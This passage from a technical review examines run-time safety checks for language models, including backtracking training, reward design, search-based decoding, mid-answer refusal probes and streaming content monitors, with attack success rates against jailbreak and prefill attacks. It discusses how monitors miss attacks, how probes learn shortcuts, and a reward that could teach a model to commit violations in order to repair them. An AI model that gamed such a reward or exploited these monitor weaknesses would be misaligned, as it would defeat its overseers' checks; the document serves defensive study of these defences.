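The original tests had not shown this. They measured usefulness on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH, where BSAFE models scored within half a percentage point of the original models. But the training mix included problems from the same two sets, so mathematics was the skill it was most likely to preserve.

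Sel and colleagues blame the data. A single model had written both the questions and the answers, and the results were generic and low-quality. The safe continuations were also unlike what the model being trained would have written.

Their new recipe, BSAFE+, works in the opposite direction. The model to be trained first writes good answers to real queries. The researchers then insert a violation into each answer at a random point where it fits the context. Because they have the original answer, they know exactly where the violation starts, how many tokens to remove and how the text should continue. With this data, the trained model won 49.4% of comparisons and the standard model 50.6%, so almost all the damage was gone.

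The published recipe uses the prompt and the first part of the good answer as input, and trains the model to produce the backtrack command and the rest of the answer. Taken literally, this would teach the model to delete good text. A command to remove X tokens makes sense only after those tokens, so the inserted violation presumably stays in the input but is excluded from the loss, as in the reset method.

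### Where reinforcement learning helps

BSAFE+ is a form of SFT, and the violations in its training data were not produced by the model being trained. RLBF adds a stage in which the model practises by writing its own answers, and a critic, another language model, marks any violations and the words they cover. The critic's instructions set a low bar for what counts as a violation. One example changes "man" to "person" in a sentence about good leaders, and another corrects advice to throw old batteries in the household rubbish. The instructions also count a refusal of a normal question as a fault, which should discourage overrefusal.

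The critic's verdict determines a reward for the whole answer. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) then compares several answers to the same prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. The researchers keep the SFT loss as an additional term so that the model keeps training on the backtrack command. After training, the model checks its own output without the critic.

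The table gives attack success rates, and its first two rows cover five Gemma 2 and LLaMA 3 models. The RL-only model received rewards for clean answers but could not backtrack. Circuit breakers are an earlier defence that alters a model's internal representations to interrupt it when it is about to produce something harmful.

| Test | Plain model | RL only | Circuit breakers | BSAFE+ (SFT only) | RLBF (full) |
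|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful text supplied mid-answer, LMSYS | 68–81% | 61–72% | – | 3–6% | 3–7% |
| Harmful queries, LMSYS | 24–28% | 22–25% | – | 14–17% | 1–2% |
| Optimized prompts, AdvBench | 65.6% | 62.6% | 10.7% | 6.6% | 4.7% |
| Optimized prompts, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 38.3% | 13.4% | 5.7% | 4.3% |
| Altered sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 81.8% | 2.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Altered sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 51.7% | 12.4% | 5.0% | 3.7% |

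When the experimenters supply the harmful text, SFT accounts for all of the improvement and reinforcement learning adds nothing. When the model produces the harmful text itself, in reply to a plain harmful query, 14% to 17% of attacks succeed after SFT alone, compared with 1% to 2% after the full method. This is probably because the model's own violations, unlike the supplied ones, don't resemble those inserted into the SFT data.

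In the other rows, the advantage of RLBF over BSAFE+ is small. On the 300 requests of HEx-PHI, the difference between 5.7% and 4.3% is about four answers. Sel and colleagues could not train each model several times, so they report no error bars. The gain on plain harmful queries is much larger and appears in all five models.

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found the same split in an earlier study of mathematics and programming, *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, which gave Google's Gemini models two attempts at each problem. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on fixed pairs of wrong and right solutions, Gemini could repair 59.8% of another model's faulty programs, up from 47.3% and close to the 60.6% it could repair after reinforcement learning. When Gemini had to correct its own programs, its second attempts were 1.8 percentage points less accurate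 than its first after SFT, but 12.2 points more accurate after reinforcement learning.

Practice on the model's own mistakes may matter more than reinforcement learning itself. In *Self-ReSET*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models, which can change course partway through their reasoning without deleting anything. They used a guard model to find the point where the reasoning became unsafe, saved everything up to that point, and had the model practise recovering from it. After this training, Qwen3 8B gave safe answers to one set of adversarial prompts 95.1% of the time. Reinforcement learning from a fixed set of unsafe beginnings reached 80.2%, slightly less than the 82.8% for reinforcement learning with no unsafe beginnings. Overrefusal rose slightly, with the model answering 96.4% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, compared with 98.8% before.

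The same experiments cast some doubt on RLBF's RL-only baseline. In them, reinforcement learning with a simple reward for safe and helpful answers raised another model's share of safe answers to direct harmful requests from 40.1% to 95.6%. In the RLBF experiments, RL alone lowered the attack success rate on harmful queries by only two to four percentage points. The models and requests differ, but a better-tuned baseline might have narrowed the gap with RLBF.

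Sel and colleagues tested how much of RLBF's safety comes from backtracking by blocking the special backtracking tokens in a trained model. Its attack success rate on harmful queries rose from 1% to 18%, compared with 24% for the plain model. Of RLBF's 23-point reduction, about 17 points therefore depend on deleting violations and about 6 on writing fewer of them. Blocking the tokens only in the middle of answers raised the rate to 7%, so many of the useful backtracks on these queries must happen elsewhere, probably near the start, where a reset would discard little more than removing the passage would. Removing a single passage is mainly better than a reset when an answer is long and mostly good, and harmful queries seldom produce such answers.

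After RLBF training, two larger models scored within half a point of their original results on four tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. These scores are weak evidence about needless backtracking, because exam questions rarely lead a model to write anything that resembles a violation.

### The reward for each outcome

The reward depends on whether the answer contained a violation and on what the model did about it.

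| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Clean answer, no backtrack | +1 |
| Violation, backtrack, good continuation | +1 |
| Violation, backtrack, continuation that is unsafe, incoherent or useless | −0.2 |
| Backtrack over a passage without a violation | −0.5 |
| Violation, no backtrack | −1 |

From these values one can work out how sure a model should be before it backtracks. Suppose it has just written a passage that is a violation with probability p, and the rest of the answer will be clean. If it leaves the passage alone, its expected reward is

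(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−1) = 1 − 2p

If it backtracks, and its repairs always succeed, the expected reward is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−0.5) = 1.5p − 0.5

Backtracking has the higher expected reward when 1.5p − 0.5 is greater than 1 − 2p, which happens when p exceeds 3/7, or about 43%. A model that maximizes this reward will therefore keep a passage that has a 40% chance of being a violation.

That risk may be reasonable for a clumsy pronoun, but it is high for dangerous instructions, and the published rewards are the same for every category. Raising the penalty for uncorrected violations from 1 to 10 would lower the threshold to 12% but cause more false alarms. After training, operators can also make backtracking more likely in a given category by raising the logit of that category's token.

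Repairs can fail. If they succeed with probability q, backtracking pays when

p > 1.5 / (2.3 + 1.2q)

The threshold is then 52% for a model that repairs half its violations. Even a model that never repairs one should backtrack when p is above 65%, because the penalty for a failed repair is only 0.2. This is a weakness in the reward. The user receives harmful text whether the model deletes one violation and then commits another or leaves a single violation uncorrected, but the penalty is 0.2 in the first case and 1 in the second.

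### Whether the model learns to err first

A repaired violation earns +1, the same as an answer that was clean from the start, so the model might learn to commit violations in order to repair them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the classic example of a robot that is rewarded for cleaning up messes and may therefore make messes on purpose.

Unlike the robot, which earns more with every mess, a model trained with RLBF can never earn more for a repaired answer than for a clean one. If repairs succeed with probability q, an answer with a violation that the model notices earns 1.2q − 0.2 on average, which is 1.2 × (1 − q) less than a clean answer. At a success rate of 90%, the difference is 0.12. The model therefore has less incentive to avoid violations as it gets better at repairs, and none if repairs always succeed.

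Suppose that, of eight answers GRPO samples for a prompt, four are clean, two contain repaired violations and two contain uncorrected ones. If clean and repaired answers earn a reward of 1 and uncorrected ones earn −1, the average is 0.5. The repaired answers are above that average, so standard GRPO raises the probability of every token in them, including the tokens of the violations. It lowers the probability of the tokens in the uncorrected answers more strongly, because their reward is further from the average. Overall, the four answers with violations average 0 and the clean ones 1, so training still favours clean answers. Once the model repairs every violation, both averages are 1 and training no longer favours clean answers over repaired ones.

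Sel and colleagues describe one counterweight, an extra penalty for reproducing violations known from the SFT data, but it does not cover new violations. A simpler remedy would be to reward a repair with 0.9 instead of 1. An error would then always lower the reward by at least 0.1, and the threshold for backtracking would rise only from 43% to 44%.

Experiments elsewhere suggest that equal rewards don't usually lead models to err on purpose. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded only the final answer, the model instead learned to give its best answer at once and stopped correcting itself. They then added a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one. Accuracy on the first attempt rose from 52.6% to 60.0% in mathematics and fell from 53.7% to 52.4% in programming. However, their training credited the first attempt only with its own result, so the later bonus did not reinforce deliberate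 mistakes. RLBF lacks that protection because it gives one reward to the whole answer.

*Reviser* (Diab, 2026) provides a small example closer to RLBF. Diab trained a 100-million-parameter model to type occasional wrong tokens and delete them, leaving the wrong tokens out of the loss. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the finished text, whether or not the model had corrected it. Deletions did not become more common; their rate went from 0.033 to 0.029 per token. Ye and colleagues' mathematics models also seldom made the mistakes they had learned to correct, though they were trained without reinforcement learning.

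The best evidence on RLBF itself comes from the test that blocked the special tokens. If the RLBF model had learned to err first, it would have produced more harmful answers than the plain model once it could no longer delete them. It produced fewer, 18% compared with 24%. This does not measure the first drafts exactly, because a model that cannot backtrack may still begin a harmful answer and then refuse in words. The test also covers only harmful queries, so it could miss a habit of making and repairing small violations in ordinary conversation. And it doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, which would require blocking the tokens in the SFT-only model as well. If that model's rate were below 18%, reinforcement learning would have made the first drafts worse even as it made the final answers safer.

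## Self-checks that need no retraining

Reset tokens and backtracking commands work only if the model has been trained to produce them, which requires training data and access to the model's weights. An operator with a finished model can still change the program that runs it. This program decides which tokens to keep, and it can prompt the model to assess its own draft or insert text that the user never sees. Some researchers have the model try several continuations and keep one that it judges harmless. Others interrupt the answer at intervals to check whether the model would refuse if it were starting afresh.

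### Trying continuations before keeping one

In *RAIN* (rewindable auto-regressive inference), Li, Wei and colleagues (2023) made base models safer without training them, by searching among possible continuations of an answer. Their program treats these continuations as a tree, in which the text written so far is the root and each branch adds a short run of tokens. The program explores the tree, has the model judge the continuations, then permanently adds one branch to the answer and starts again from the longer text. Because it adds text only after a search ends, users never see a passage disappear, which might happen with the backtracking methods.

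A search cycle begins at the root, where the model samples several continuations and the program records the probability p of each. The program then follows the branch with the highest priority:

priority = v + c × p × √N / (1 + n)

Here v is the average score of the text explored through that branch, n is the number of visits to it, N is the total number of visits to all the branches at the same fork, and c is a constant that Li and colleagues set to 2. The first term favours branches that have scored well, and the second favours probable branches that the search has rarely visited.

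At the end of a branch, the program shows the model the text and prompts it to choose one of two labelled options for the assistant's response, "harmless" (+1) or "harmful" (−1). Some models tend to choose option A regardless of its content, so the program repeats the prompt with the options swapped and averages the two scores. It then updates v and n for every branch on the path, samples new continuations from the end of the path, and rewinds to the root for the next cycle.

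Suppose the partial answer about the forgetful aunt ends with "To keep her from worrying", and the model generates three possible continuations.

| Continuation | Probability | Priority after one cycle | Priority after two cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept the bank's messages | 0.6 | −0.40 | −0.15 |
| Read the messages together | 0.3 | 0.60 | 1.42 |
| Ask the bank to write less often | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.28 |

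In the first cycle, the program has not visited any continuations, so it takes the most probable one, which the model judges harmful. In the second cycle, reading the messages together has the highest priority. The model judges it harmless, so the third cycle explores what could follow it. The search ends when the most-visited branch has a high enough average score or the program reaches a maximum number of cycles. The program then adds the most-visited branch to the answer.

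RAIN also needs fewer cycles because it applies part of each branch's score to neighbouring branches with a similar meaning. A small separate language model measures the similarity. If all the branches at a fork are similar and score badly, RAIN adds another.

Li and colleagues tested the method on sensitive questions from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, with GPT-4 as the judge. The share of harmless answers from LLaMA 30B rose from 82% to 97%, and the answers stayed about as helpful. When ten people judged answers from LLaMA 2 13B, the harmless share rose from 89.5% to 96.6%.

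Smaller models gained much less. LLaMA 7B improved only from 64.4% to 69.3%, and two GPT-Neo models with fewer than 3 billion parameters did not improve, probably because small models are poor judges. Li and colleagues compared the models' verdicts with GPT-4's and found that LLaMA 7B agreed 52% of the time, the 13B version 60%, the 30B version 81% and LLaMA 2 70B 98%. The 30B model's 81% need not mean that it catches most harmful answers, because if 82% of the answers in a test are harmless, a judge that calls everything harmless is right 82% of the time.

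The same judge did worse without RAIN's search. Li and colleagues had LLaMA 30B write 500 complete answers to each question and choose the best. Of the chosen answers, 88.1% were harmless, compared with 97.0% for RAIN. For the 7B model, 500 attempts brought no improvement. Li and colleagues suggest that random sampling cannot cover so many possible texts. But over four in five of the 30B model's answers were harmless before any selection, so 500 attempts should nearly always include a harmless one. The harder task is probably picking it out with an unreliable judge, and RAIN averages many of the judge's verdicts before choosing the next few words.

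With RAIN's search, LLaMA 30B took 4.4 times as long to answer and LLaMA 2 70B took 3.8 times as long. An answer that normally takes LLaMA 30B 6 seconds would take about 26. Li and colleagues suggest fine-tuning a model on RAIN's answers instead, which would move the extra computation to training but remove the check at run time.

RAIN also lowered the success rate of automatically optimized attack prompts on Vicuna, a chat model based on LLaMA. The rate fell from 94% to 19% for the 33B version but only from 86% to 72% for the 7B version. These attacks did not target the self-evaluation, and Li and colleagues claim no robustness against attacks that do.

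Later decoding methods made self-evaluation faster or used it for another purpose. *Alignment-Enhanced Decoding* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) has the model predict each token a second time from its answer but not the request, and gives that prediction more weight when the request seems to give the model conflicting goals. This adds only 4% to the generation time. *SED* (Luo, Han and colleagues, 2024), short for self-evaluation decoding, tries several tokens wherever the model is unsure and has it rate the resulting answers, but it aims for correct answers and includes training in evaluation. *CARE* (2025) uses a guard model for detection, rolls back a buffer of recent tokens, and uses the model's own critique to guide the rewriting.

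### Opening a new turn in the middle of an answer

A chat model receives a conversation as one long text, with special tokens marking where each speaker's turn begins. The tokens that open the model's own turn, called the assistant header, come right after the user's message. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) inserts this header again while the model is writing. The model then starts a new turn with both the request and its partial output in context, and the start of a turn is where it has learned to refuse harmful requests.

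The team, from ByteDance Seed and three American universities, uses shallow alignment instead of trying to fix it. The program gives the model new first tokens about every hundred tokens. The check runs on a copy of the conversation that reuses the KV cache, so the original answer can continue unchanged if the check finds nothing.

In the version called rethinking, the model writes up to 20 tokens after the inserted header. If those tokens contain a refusal, the program sends the refusal to the user and halts the answer. Otherwise it discards the tokens. Rethinking needs no training data and no access to the model's internal states, so Zhang and colleagues could test it on Claude Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's public interface. They imitated the header by adding another assistant turn. Claude alone refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens of a harmful answer, but with rethinking it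 refused at least 90% of the time at every length tested, up to 2,500 tokens.

In the linear-probe version, the model writes nothing. The program takes the model's internal state h at one token of the inserted header, in a layer near the middle of the network, and computes

P(harmful) = σ(w · h + b)

where σ is the logistic function, and w and b are a set of weights and a constant learned from labelled examples. If the probe classifies the state as harmful, the program halts the answer. The language model itself stays unchanged, but somebody has to train the probe. Zhang and colleagues used 600,000 examples, taken at intervals of 25 tokens from 30,000 conversations.

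Both versions only halt the answer and cannot replace the faulty passage.

### Why a longer answer is easier to judge

Zhang and colleagues plotted the internal states of Llama 3.1 8B at several points in harmful and harmless answers. Immediately after the request, the states for the two kinds of answer overlapped. Further into the answer, they became more distinct at the inserted header but more mixed at the last token the model had written. A likely explanation is that the state at an ordinary token mainly helps predict the next word, whereas the header comes just before the model answers or refuses.

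Such plots reduce thousands of dimensions to two and can mislead, so probe accuracy is better evidence. Probes at the header classified over 99.5% of held-out examples correctly in every model family tested, and they consistently did better than probes at the last written token. Replacing the header with a plain line break gave a much weaker signal, so a pause in the text is not enough.

This growth in separability would explain how some disguised requests get past a request-level refusal. *HARC* (2026), which trains models to link their internal signals of harm and refusal, describes a kind of code-based adversarial prompt that suppresses both signals at the end of the request. The harm signal appears only once the model is writing its response.

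More text does not always help a self-check. In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) append the neutral words "Note that this is" to a partial output and measure how likely the model is to continue with "illegal and unethical". The signal was strongest right after a harmful passage and much weaker when the check came later. For an unmodified Qwen2.5 7B, the signals for harmful and harmless answers overlapped considerably when the researchers checked at the end, and much less when they checked during the writing and took the strongest signal.

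The two findings are compatible. The harmful answers in the Any-Depth Alignment tests are harmful almost from the first word, so every further sentence adds evidence. But when an answer has only one harmful passage, the sentences after it can dilute the evidence. Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned a copy of the model to make the signal clearer, so their full method needs some training.

### Refusals after 500 harmful tokens

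Zhang and colleagues needed long harmful answers to test the method at greater depths than earlier prefill tests. Safety-trained models rarely write such answers, so the researchers fine-tuned a GPT model to comply with harmful requests, and its answers averaged over 3,500 tokens. The table gives the results for Gemma 2 9B when its response was prefilled with the first 500 tokens of one of these answers. Deep alignment is Qi and colleagues' recovery training, and self-reflection means asking the model whether its previous response was harmful. Llama Guard 4 and Granite Guardian 3.3 are guard models from Meta and IBM.

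| Method | Refusals, four harmful sets | False positives, XSTest | False positives, worst of seven ordinary benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0–1.3% | 14.0% | 1.5% |
| Deep alignment | 47.0–61.3% | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| Self-reflection | 95.0–99.2% | 20.6% | 3.4% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 91.0–94.9% | 1.3% | 13.2% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 95.6–99.6% | 8.6% | 3.1% |
| Rethinking | 79.2–93.6% | 6.2% | 0.6% |
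| Linear probe | 99.7–100% | 0.4% | 1.8% |

The base model, ordinary safety-trained Gemma without an added check, almost never refused after 500 harmful tokens. Recovery training, which had used at most 100 harmful tokens, restored only about half of the refusals. The probe stopped nearly every answer, and did so in other models at depths of up to 2,500 tokens.

The false-positive rates aren't directly comparable because they count different things. XSTest consists of harmless requests with alarming words in them, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. The base model refused 14.0% of these, and the figure for deep alignment also counts the model's own refusals. For the other methods, Zhang and colleagues counted only the alarms raised by the check. Gemma with the probe would therefore still refuse at least 14.0% of the requests and perhaps 14.4%. The probe adds very little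 overrefusal, but it can't reduce the model's own refusals, which happen before the probe has an answer to judge.

The seven ordinary benchmarks cover mathematics, programming and general knowledge. The probe raised no false alarms on four of them, and its highest false-alarm rate was 1.8%, on a set of reasoning puzzles. Llama Guard 4 did well on XSTest but flagged 13.2% of the answers on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge. A check that handles alarming words well can therefore still raise false alarms on ordinary subject matter.

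### Results on text the models wrote themselves

In the prefill tests, Gemma had to judge another model's writing. Zhang and colleagues also used four kinds of adversarial prompt to have each model write its own answer, and applied the checks every 25 tokens. An attack counted as successful if no check flagged the answer. The figures are attack success rates on 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, averaged over the four kinds of prompt.

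| Model | No check | Self-reflection | Granite Guardian 3.3 | Rethinking | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 47.0% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 4.5% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 7.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 76.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 19.5% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.0% | 62.5% | 0.0% | 31.5% | 5.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 98.0% | 35.0% | 0.0% | 60.0% | 2.0% |

The probe worked well on all five models, but Granite Guardian did better on four of them, usually by only one or two requests out of 50. The probe's advantage in the prefill test does not carry over to answers the models wrote themselves. Zhang and colleagues say in their abstract that the method reduces average attack success below 3%. That holds for every model except Qwen on AdvBench, but for none on JailbreakBench, a second set of 100 requests, where the averages ranged from 3.5% to 8.0%.

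Rethinking depends much more on the model. It relies on refusals the model learned in safety training, so it worked well on the two Llama models and poorly on Ministral, where 60% of attacks still succeeded. Self-reflection, which asks the model about its answer, also failed on the weaker models. With Gemma, though, it let through 0.5% of attacks, compared with 19.5% for rethinking. Its drawback was a 20.6% false-positive rate on XSTest.

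Counting an attack as stopped whenever any check raises an alarm can make all of these methods look more effective than they are, because the alarm may come too late. Their results may also be inflated because none of the four kinds of attack was designed to evade the check.

### What the checks cost

Zhang and colleagues measured the time and memory needed for one check on models with 8 billion parameters. For a 10,000-token response, a guard model took nearly 500 milliseconds and 938 megabytes of memory because it had to read the whole text. The probe took about 25 milliseconds and 2 to 3 megabytes, regardless of the response's length. A guard model could check faster by keeping its own cache between checks, but this would use more memory.

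A probe check takes about as long as writing one token, so one check every 25 tokens adds roughly 4% to the generation time. Rethinking writes up to 20 tokens at each check, which means as many as 80% more tokens at the same interval, or 20% more if the checks are 100 tokens apart. Both methods take much less time than RAIN's search, which multiplies the generation time by about four, but they produce a refusal instead of the complete answer that RAIN gives.

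The probe also requires access to the model's internal states, which outside customers of a hosted model usually lack.

### Whether the model knows its text is harmful

Zhang and colleagues write that aligned chat models "inherently know" when their continuation is harmful, and they describe the probe as a way to unlock that knowledge. Rethinking offers some direct support for this claim. The model gets no labelled examples or definition of harm, yet it refuses to continue a text it was writing a moment earlier, so something in the request and the partial output must trigger the refusal. The probe is more accurate, but it is less clear what it shows about the model.

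A linear probe learns from labels supplied by people or other programs. If it then classifies new examples correctly, the model's internal states must contain information that correlates with those labels. But that information may not be about harm, and the model may not use it. A probe could probably also learn to tell formal from casual answers, but that wouldn't show that the model objects to either.

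The training data could have allowed such a shortcut. *Any-Depth Alignment* states in its main text that both harmful and harmless examples came from two collections of conversations, WildChat and WildJailbreak, but in its appendix that the harmful ones came from the fine-tuned GPT model that also wrote the answers for the prefill tests. If the appendix is right, a probe that learned only to recognize that model's style could score nearly 100% on the prefill tests and still raise few false alarms on ordinary benchmarks.

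Probes on requests have relied on shortcuts of this kind before. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate malicious from harmless requests. The probes were over 98% accurate on examples from the same datasets, but the same kind of probe caught between 0% and 43% of harmful requests from two unseen datasets. Simple classifiers that only count words and short phrases did nearly as well on the familiar datasets, so high accuracy there did not require understanding harm.

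Wang and colleagues then kept the form of the harmful requests but replaced their content, so that a request asking how to make a bomb instead asked how to make bread. The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these harmless requests correctly. When the researchers reworded them, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes had largely learned how malicious requests in their training data were phrased. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless requests in XSTest.

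The Any-Depth Alignment probe does better than that. It flagged only 0.4% of the answers to XSTest requests, so it probably doesn't just react to alarming words. It also stopped most attacks in which the five models wrote their own harmful answers, so it must have learned more than the style of one GPT model. It could still be detecting something narrower than harm, such as detailed, compliant instructions on a dangerous subject. To find out, researchers could test the probe on equally detailed guides to harmless tasks, written by the same GPT model, and on well-meant safety advice about dangerous subjects. The benchmarks in the paper don't isolate either case.

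Even when inserted text does improve detection, the improvement may not come from a concept of harm. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) appended short instructions to users' requests and measured a probe's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random malicious request above a random harmless one. For Llama 3.1 8B, asking the model to label the request "malicious" or "benign" raised the AUC by 3.8 points. Asking it to choose between the unexplained labels "A" and "B" raised it by 3.6 points, while appending an irrelevant fact had no effect.

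Asking the model to classify seems to matter more than telling it what to look for, although naming the real categories did help when the probe's false-alarm rate was limited to 1%. David and Fomin explicitly do not claim that their probe detects actual harmfulness. Their experiments concern requests, but the assistant header may work similarly, by bringing the model to a point where it has to choose how to respond.

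That choice is between answering and refusing, so a probe at the header might detect an approaching refusal instead of harm. Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that internal states at the last token of a request grouped by whether the request was harmful. At the last of the special tokens that follow the request, they grouped by whether the model would refuse, and harmful requests that the model accepted grouped with the harmless ones. A single analysis in *Any-Depth Alignment* also suggests that the probe might detect refusal. Parts of Gemma 2 linked to refusal were almost inactive during a harmful answer and became active at the inserted header.

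However, the states at the header must contain more than the model's decision to refuse. In a version of Qwen that DeepSeek had trained for reasoning, rethinking produced relatively few refusals, while the probe still stopped nearly every harmful answer. Zhang and colleagues take the extra information to be an unspoken judgement of harm, but a probe that had learned the style of the harmful test answers would give the same result.

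Changing a model's internal states can test this more directly than reading them with a probe. Zhao, Huang and colleagues shifted the states for harmless requests along the direction that separates harmful from harmless ones, then asked the model whether the request could cause harm. Its answer tended to change from "No" to "Certainly". Shifting the states along the refusal direction made the model refuse, but usually left the answer at "No". This is causal evidence that models represent harm and use that representation when judging a request. *Any-Depth Alignment* includes no comparable experiment on the direction its probe learned, so it is unclear whether the probe reads that representation or something that usually accompanies it.

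The difference matters when the model changes. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning Gemma on harmless instructions, the probe still stopped over 99% of harmful answers in the 100-token prefill test. But against one kind of adversarial prompt, for which Gemma wrote its own answers, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 44%. Every answer that raised no alarm counted as a success, so some of those answers may have been harmless. If most were harmful, the probe could still recognize harmful text from the GPT model but had lost much of its ability to recognize Gemma's own.

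## How early an unfinished answer can be judged

*Any-Depth Alignment* found that harmful and harmless answers become easier to tell apart inside the model writing them as the text grows. Operators of an external monitor have to decide how much of an answer it should read before it can stop the writing. Two monitors from 2025, built for unfinished text, give an idea of how much accuracy is lost by judging an answer early.

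### Whole-answer classifiers on fragments

Most moderation classifiers learn from finished answers with one label each. An operator can still run one while an answer is being written by giving it the text so far after every token, as if it were complete. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) tried this with classifiers based on Qwen2.5 models and compared them with their own streaming content monitor. The table gives macro F1 scores. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are right, with recall, the share of cases found. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for harmful and harmless answers.

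| Model size (parameters) | Whole-answer classifier, finished answers | Same classifier, fragments | Streaming content monitor, fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 95.7% | 88.8% | 95.6% |
| 1.5 billion | 98.2% | 87.8% | 97.9% |
| 7 billion | 92.8% | 78.6% | 97.5% |

False alarms caused most of the losses. On fragments, the largest classifier still caught 98.4% of harmful answers, but it stopped 36.8% of harmless answers, compared with 6.7% when it read them whole. It had never been trained on fragments, so it had not learned that an answer can start alarmingly and end harmlessly. It also had a chance to raise a false alarm at every token.

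The subject of the request probably contributed to the classifier's errors too. Based on the dataset's counts, a rule that stopped every answer to a harmful request would catch 98.8% of harmful answers and stop 37.5% of harmless ones, almost the same as the classifier's results. This doesn't prove that the classifier followed such a rule, because Li and colleagues do not break down its errors by request.

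The comparison may also be a little unfair to the ordinary classifiers. The researchers tuned how many harmful tokens would trigger a halt, up to a maximum of ten. The two larger classifiers ended up at that maximum, so with a higher limit they might have halted fewer harmless answers.

Training on whole answers can also make a monitor slow to catch unsafe ones. In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that checks an answer after each sentence. When they trained it only on whole answers, it caught 53.9% of the unsafe answers in one benchmark by the end of the first sentence. Adding unfinished answers to the training raised this to 83.5%.

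### How the streaming content monitor learns

Li and colleagues needed labels showing which words in an answer were harmful so that they could train a monitor on single tokens. They built FineHarm, a set of about 29,000 requests and answers, partly from an existing safety dataset and partly from answers by a model without safety training. They labelled each new answer by a vote among three moderation services. They then used a language model to split every answer into sentences and mark each sentence as harmful or harmless. In the harmful sentences, they labelled nouns, verbs and other content words as harmful, and words such as "of" and "the" as harmless.

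These labels effectively mark whole sentences, leaving out only the small words. In a sentence about hiding the bank's messages from a forgetful aunt, "bank" and "messages" would both be labeled harmful. The method still worked better than two alternatives the researchers tried, one of which had a language model delete as few words as possible to make the answer harmless.

They also filtered the answers, keeping harmful ones only if at least one sentence was labeled harmful and harmless ones only if none was. The number of harmful answers fell from 14,064 to 12,837, and the number of harmless ones from 29,564 to 16,245. If this filter accounts for the whole drop, it removed 45% of the harmless answers because they contained a sentence labeled harmful.

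The monitor is a Qwen2.5 model with two small classifiers attached. One scores every token. The other scores the whole answer from the model's state at the last token, and the researchers remove it after training. Training minimizes

L = α × L_token + (1 − α) × L_answer + β × L_logic

The first two terms are ordinary classification losses, and α and β are weights. The third term links the two classifiers. If h is the score for the whole answer and m is the highest score of any token in it, then

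L_logic = −log(1 − h + h × m)

Suppose the whole answer scores 0.9 but no token scores above 0.1. The expression in brackets is then 0.19 and the loss is 1.66. If one token's score rises to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.09. To keep the loss low, an answer that the second classifier scores as harmful must contain at least one token that the first also scores as harmful. Both classifiers use the same underlying model, so training on whole answers also affects the token scores. Without the third term, macro F1 fell from 97.9% to 92.5% for the 1.5-billion-parameter monitor and from 97.5% to 96.1% for the largest.

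In use, the monitor halts the answer at the fourth token that scores above a threshold. By then it had processed an average of 18% of a harmful answer, or about 75 words of a typical one in FineHarm. It caught about half of the harmful answers within the first 10% of the text and over 80% within the first 30%. Operators can change the number of high-scoring tokens required to halt an answer. Increasing it from one to ten raised precision from about 84% to 98% and lowered recall from about 99% to 91%.

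The largest monitor caught 97.2% of harmful answers and stopped 2.3% of harmless ones. Even a perfect check on requests would have stopped 37.5% of the harmless answers, which is good evidence for checking the output. But the practical advantage is smaller than it looks, because many of those answers are presumably refusals, and stopping a refusal does little harm.

The monitor never resets its count of tokens flagged as harmful, so false alarms could add up and stop a long harmless answer. If each harmless token had an independent 0.1% chance of being falsely flagged, the monitor would stop fewer than one in a thousand harmless answers of 400 tokens but 57% of those of 4,000 tokens. Harmless answers in FineHarm average 216 words, so the tests would not reveal this problem.

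The largest monitor scored much lower on other data. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, tested it on three other sets of answers. Its F1 for harmful answers was 59.8%, 83.4% and 80.4%, compared with 97.2% on FineHarm. The datasets define "harmful" differently, which probably explains part of the drop. Qwen3Guard, the other monitor built for unfinished text, scored only one or two points higher on the same three sets.

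### Three risk levels and a small loss of accuracy

Alibaba's Qwen team describes two versions of a safety monitor in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). One reads whole answers and writes out a verdict. The other, the streaming version, is a separate model that runs alongside the model writing the answer and receives each token as soon as it appears. A small classifier on the streaming version's last layer gives each token a risk level and, if necessary, a category of harm. A second classifier does the same for the request. The streaming version processes each token only once, whereas the whole-answer version has to reread all the text so far at each check.

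Both versions use three risk levels: safe, unsafe and controversial. Content is controversial if its harmfulness depends on the context or the operator's policy. The operator treats controversial text as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode. To find controversial examples, the team trained a stricter model and a more lenient one, then applied the label where the two models disagreed.

The team also had to find the token at which each harmful answer in the training data became harmful. At every possible cut-off point, several language models continued the text, and the whole-answer version judged the continuations. The cut-off counted as unsafe if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and if another model, told to consider only the text before the cut-off, also judged that text unsafe. The first token to meet both conditions marked the boundary, and every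 later token received the same label as the whole answer. In use, the monitor reports a problem only after two tokens in a row are flagged.

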